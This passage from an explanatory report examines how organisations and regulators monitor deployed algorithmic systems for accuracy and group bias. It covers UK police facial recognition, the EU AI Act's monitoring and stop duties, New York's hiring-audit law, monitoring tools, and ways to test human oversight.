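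The police also had the essential finding years before the public did. Routine monitoring would instead have helped show whether human checks were removing the false matches. If operators had recorded every match they rejected, with the person's sex and ethnic group, forces could have compared rejection rates. They could also have given operators searches with known answers to see how many false matches got through.

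In both British cases, the operator knew of the disparity but had no fixed limit that obliged it to stop or repair the system. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that the department retrains the model if a fairness assessment finds disparities, but it sets no level of disparity at which the department must switch the model off.

These cases cannot show how often monitoring works, because successes mostly go unreported, as they do in incident databases. One exception is Essex Police, which paused its use of live facial recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) mentions the pause because the regulator was about to audit the force. Failures are also more likely to be documented when organisations are open about their systems. Amsterdam immediately gave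 Lighthouse Reports the kind of material it had fought for more than a year to obtain in other investigations. As a result, one of the best-documented failures comes from a city that tested its model unusually thoroughly.

It is also hard to tell why Amsterdam stopped when the British authorities did not. Its indicators may have been more persuasive, but the city was cancelling a three-month pilot, whereas the police had relied on face searches for about a decade. Smart Check had failed on performance as well as fairness, so the city lost little by abandoning it. If the model had found much more fraud than staff did, the city would have faced the same choice as the police, and its 2023 decision does not show what it would have done.

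## What the law requires to be monitored, and what organisations do monitor

No rule specified when the British welfare department or police forces had to stop using a system with known disparities. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to monitor high-risk systems, report serious incidents and suspend use when a risk appears. But the Act sets no numerical limit for error or unfairness, and an amendment of July 2026 postponed most of the duties to December 2027 or later. For now, an organisation's monitoring depends largely on its own priorities and the tools it has bought.

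### The employer's duties and the vendor's

The Act divides the work between the deployer, which uses a system, and the provider, which develops or markets it. In the invented hiring example, these are the employer and its software vendor. Article 26 requires the employer to do the following:

1. Assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
2. Monitor the system on the basis of the vendor's instructions for use, and pass relevant findings to the vendor.
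3. Suspend use if there is reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must also inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, without undue delay.
4. Report any serious incident immediately, first to the vendor and then to the importer or distributor and the authority.
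5. Keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months.

The second step ties the employer's monitoring to the vendor's instructions. If those instructions cover audio quality and overall accuracy but not true positive rates by group, an employer could follow them fully and never see the 20-point gap between native speakers and other applicants. The third step requires judgment, because EU product law treats something as a risk if the potential harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, and the employer has to decide whether a 20-point gap meets that test.

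The minimum period for keeping logs is also short for this task. If the employer can judge recruits only after six months in the job, it could lawfully delete the scores just as it starts to learn how well the recruits perform.

Article 72 gives the vendor a broader duty to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Much of this data has to come from deployers. Pooling it would help most with small groups. After one week with 100 applicants, a single employer can measure the gap in true positive rates only to within about 30 percentage points, while a vendor with 25 such customers could measure it to within about 6. The vendor would still have to check each employer's figures separately.

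Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the vendor must report a serious incident to the authority once it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is generally 15 days after the vendor learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination counts. Medical device manufacturers have to report only these breaches under the Act, because device law already covers deaths and injuries.

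Incident reporting suits sudden harm better than systemic bias. A patient's death happens on a specific date, but a gap in true positive rates between groups becomes reportable only when someone concludes that it probably breaks the law. An organisation that never compares groups will never reach that conclusion, so it will not report the gap.

### What changed in July 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the main rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, welfare and policing to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 are outside the postponed chapter, but they cover only high-risk systems, and that chapter contains the rules that define those systems. In practice, the two articles therefore have little to apply to before the same dates.

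Many existing systems will stay outside the rules for longer. A system already on the market or in service by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely without these duties. This exemption is awkward for monitoring because a model that nobody updates is especially exposed to drift.

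The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which it says had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) regards the Act's demands on high-risk systems as excessive and the changes as more cosmetic than real. She argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

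The original Act required the Commission to issue a template for vendors' monitoring plans in a binding legal act by February 2026. Under the amendment, the Commission instead has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance that includes a template. The plan is still compulsory, as part of the system's technical documentation. A vendor of hiring software that waits for the template will have three months to write its plan.

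Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). CEN-CENELEC announced the first, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026 (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The other standards were still in development in October.

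The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews each standard against the Act. Vendors who follow a standard can presume that they comply with the matching requirements only once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, not as soon as the standard is published. EN 18286 is also a standard for organising work in any sector. It can help a vendor run a monitoring procedure, but it is probably too general to settle what gap between groups is too large for a hiring tool.

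Settling such questions requires value judgements as well as technical ones. This gives some weight to the European Ombudsman's request for a more open process, made in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

Two smaller changes affect who sees the results of monitoring. If the same company provides both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, serious incident reports generally go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. National bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can now obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body could use this power to obtain a hiring tool's error rates by group, but only if someone has already calculated them.

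### Permission to look for bias

Calculating measures of bias can require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, which EU data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The European Union's stated reason is that a deployer's own actions can also produce bias, and that harmful bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk class.

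The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
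- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have sufficed.

These conditions fit a single audit more easily than continuous monitoring. An employer that deletes its records of ethnic origin after correcting a gap cannot use them to check whether the gap returns. It could keep the totals for each group, if they are large enough not to identify anyone, and collect fresh data later. A vendor could also pool these totals from many employers without receiving individual records. The proposal to use multi-party computation would need a legal check, because a third party would hold part of the encoded data.

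Sex, age and nationality are not special categories of personal data, so organisations that already hold this information can usually compare outcomes by these characteristics without relying on Article 4a. They still need an ordinary legal basis.

The article permits deployers to look for bias but explicitly does not require them to. This gives employers an incentive not to look. An employer that finds a serious gap may have to suspend its system and notify an authority, while one that does not look keeps its system running and has less to explain. Other discrimination law still applies to both, but an applicant who suspects bias will find it harder to prove if the employer has no figures.

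### Bias audits in New York and device monitoring in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

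The law does not require the tool to be accurate, and it sets no minimum ratio. In the invented example, an audit of this kind by first language would report a ratio of 0.80 but would not show the difference in true positive rates. Audits are also a year apart, so a difference that arose just after one could continue until the next. In that time, an employer with 50 applicants a week would wrongly reject about 60 more suitable people from the smaller group than if it treated them like native speakers.

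Compliance is hard to establish. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

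American rules for medical AI focus instead on harm to patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. A sepsis model that misses slightly more patients each year may never lead to a report, because nobody at the bedside can connect a death with an alert that did not sound. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in everyday use, including what should trigger a response, but this request does not create a duty to monitor.

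### What hospitals and monitoring tools check

Hospitals check their predictive models for accuracy more often than for bias. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had done so for bias. Federal figures for 2024 were higher, at roughly four-fifths for accuracy and three-quarters for bias, so the gap may be closing.

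These surveys rely on what hospitals report about themselves. A hospital that once compared a model's accuracy for men and women could truthfully answer that it had evaluated the model for bias. That answer would not show whether the hospital had compared enough patients or repeated the comparison since.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on monitoring in real use, 37 of them academic and the rest mostly the websites of monitoring tools. The most frequently monitored properties were operational performance (such as speed, cost and failures), input drift, safety, and drift in the system's outputs. Predictive performance also received substantial attention, but fairness received comparatively little. Only two sources covered concept drift, which unlabelled data may not reveal at all.

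A shortage of methods does not fully explain the neglect of fairness. Seventeen sources offered some way to monitor fairness, safety or related concerns, but only four described the lack of such monitoring as a problem. Naveed and colleagues suspect that this low number reflects a narrow view of monitoring rather than a mature field. It is at least consistent with weak demand, since engineers tend to complain about alerts that wake them up, and fairness gaps rarely trigger such alerts.

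The review lists 60 tools, including 22 open-source ones and 24 that companies sell as online services. The table shows how much a few well-known tools differ, using details from Naveed and colleagues and from Narla.

| Tool | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AIF360 and Fairlearn (open source) | Fairness between groups, at a single point in time |
| Amazon SageMaker Clarify (cloud service) | Bias measures, recalculated on live data at set intervals |
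| TensorFlow Data Validation (open source) | Data before they reach the model |
| Evidently (open source) | Input data, model outputs and the steps that agents take |
| Superwise (online service) | Four of the five parts of a system that the review distinguishes |

No source in the review covered all five parts of an AI system: data preparation, the model, any agent built on it, the computers that run it, and the application where people use its outputs. An employer that has bought a monitoring tool may therefore still be monitoring only part of its system.

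As Narla describes it, Clarify raises an alert when the confidence interval for a bias measure falls entirely outside an allowed range. This prevents many false alarms but delays the detection of bias against small groups. Suppose the employer with 100 applicants a week allows a gap of 10 percentage points in true positive rates. If the interval is calculated weekly and has a margin of 30 points, the measured gap must exceed 40 points to trigger an alert. A true gap of 20 points would trigger one in only about one week in ten. Unlike a CUSUM chart, Clarify does not combine evidence across weeks.

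Buyers have little evidence of how well the tools work. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on datasets or under controlled conditions, and nine tested monitoring in live use. Some vendors instead advertise their scale, such as Superwise, which reports having monitored more than ten billion model outputs. This shows that the service can handle heavy traffic, but buyers also need to know how many failures it missed.

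### Who acts on an alarm

In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, people mostly choose what to measure by hand and set the alarm limits with partial help from software. Engineers then complain of false and badly prioritised alerts. The researchers recommend testing a proposed limit on a later period than the one used to set it, and checking a sample of cases that raised no alarm. Without that sample, staff who keep adjusting the limit in response to false alarms will learn nothing about the failures it misses.

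Software usually sends the alert, but people have to work out what it means. The most common difficulty in the review was finding the cause, which 31 sources mentioned. Thirty sources mentioned unclear responsibilities and missing skills, and only ten offered any help with them. In the hiring example, a sudden gap between language groups could come from worse microphones, an update to the transcription module, or a new advertising campaign. The technician who receives the alert may control none of these. If the teams haven't agreed in advance who investigates, each can reasonably assume the fault lies with another.

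The cause may also lie outside both the employer and its vendor. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to examine a recruitment system that uses another company's language model to read résumés and score applicants (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). The vendor of such a system is responsible for its compliance but may lack the technical information to demonstrate it, which makes it hard for the employer to oversee the system. The Act requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs, and the July amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Advance notice of model updates would be a particularly useful part of such an agreement, because the technician could first check whether the gap opened on the day of an update.

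When monitoring reveals a problem, someone must decide whether to stop the system. The Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, but Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping depends on institutions as much as on equipment. He describes a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although the hazard was visible and anyone was allowed to press it. He died ten days later. An overseer of hiring software has a harder decision, because the evidence is weaker and a manager may object to the delay.

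Perez had two language models classify reports of AI harm, and found no report that the system was stopped in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, such as someone with the authority to act. For physical harms and incidents involving AI agents, it was mostly technical. The 80% figure is uncertain, because a news report may omit that a company later switched its system off. But the distinction between institutional and technical gaps fits the British cases, in which the authorities could easily have stopped their systems and chose to keep using them.

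Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume.

Repairing a system before restarting it can make it a new system in law. Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a fresh conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements before it goes into use. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. An outbreak changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model for about a month and adds fairness constraints, while the hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy remains stable. The provider insists that it is still the same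 system, but many clinicians consider it a different one that needs a full reassessment.

Providers can avoid some of these disputes by specifying changes in the original assessment, since changes planned there do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA similarly allows manufacturers to obtain approval for specified future changes. A monitoring plan could therefore state which alarms lead to retraining, on what data, and which tests the new version must pass. Without such a plan, the cost of reassessment gives a provider a reason not to update a drifting model.

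### Paperwork and tests

An organisation could formally meet many of these duties without effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of items that might be on an auditor's checklist: the overseer knows about automation bias, has received adequate training, and has a stop button. An employer could tick all three after an hour's course, and its overseers might still approve every faulty score. The researchers warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choices afterwards as the best available.

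New York's experience makes this worry more credible. The city's rule is much more precise than the AI Act's and even specifies the ratio that auditors must calculate, yet an employer can fully comply by publishing a bad result and changing nothing.

As an alternative, Langer and colleagues describe testing oversight directly. Overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the decisions that needed overriding. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes time and expertise that small companies may not have. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues therefore suggest combining tests with checklists, for instance by requiring a test where a checklist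 gives no clear answer.

That trigger seems too narrow, because a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. For example, a record that the overseer attended a course is little evidence of skill. It would be safer to require a small test for every high-risk use and a larger one after a poor result. With 80 planted errors and 80 sound outputs, at two minutes a file, the small test would take a little over five hours of staff time. Several overseers could share that work if the employer wanted only their average result.

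Such a test covers people who check single outputs. To test those who watch totals, an employer could adapt a method recommended by Naveed and colleagues, who deliberately introduce faults to see whether a monitor leads engineers to the right cause. The employer could load altered records with a known gap between groups into a copy of the dashboard, then time how long someone takes to notice the gap, find its source and order a stop. The drill would also show whether the person named in the documents has the authority to give that order.

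Documents are still needed because a test result means little without a record of the limit in force, the system version and the person responsible. They also make it harder to move the limit after an unwelcome alarm. Langer and colleagues argue for combining documents with tests, but their position paper does not report a trial. A regulator could test this by asking some organisations for checklists alone and others for checklists and drills, then comparing how quickly each group detects and stops the next real failure.
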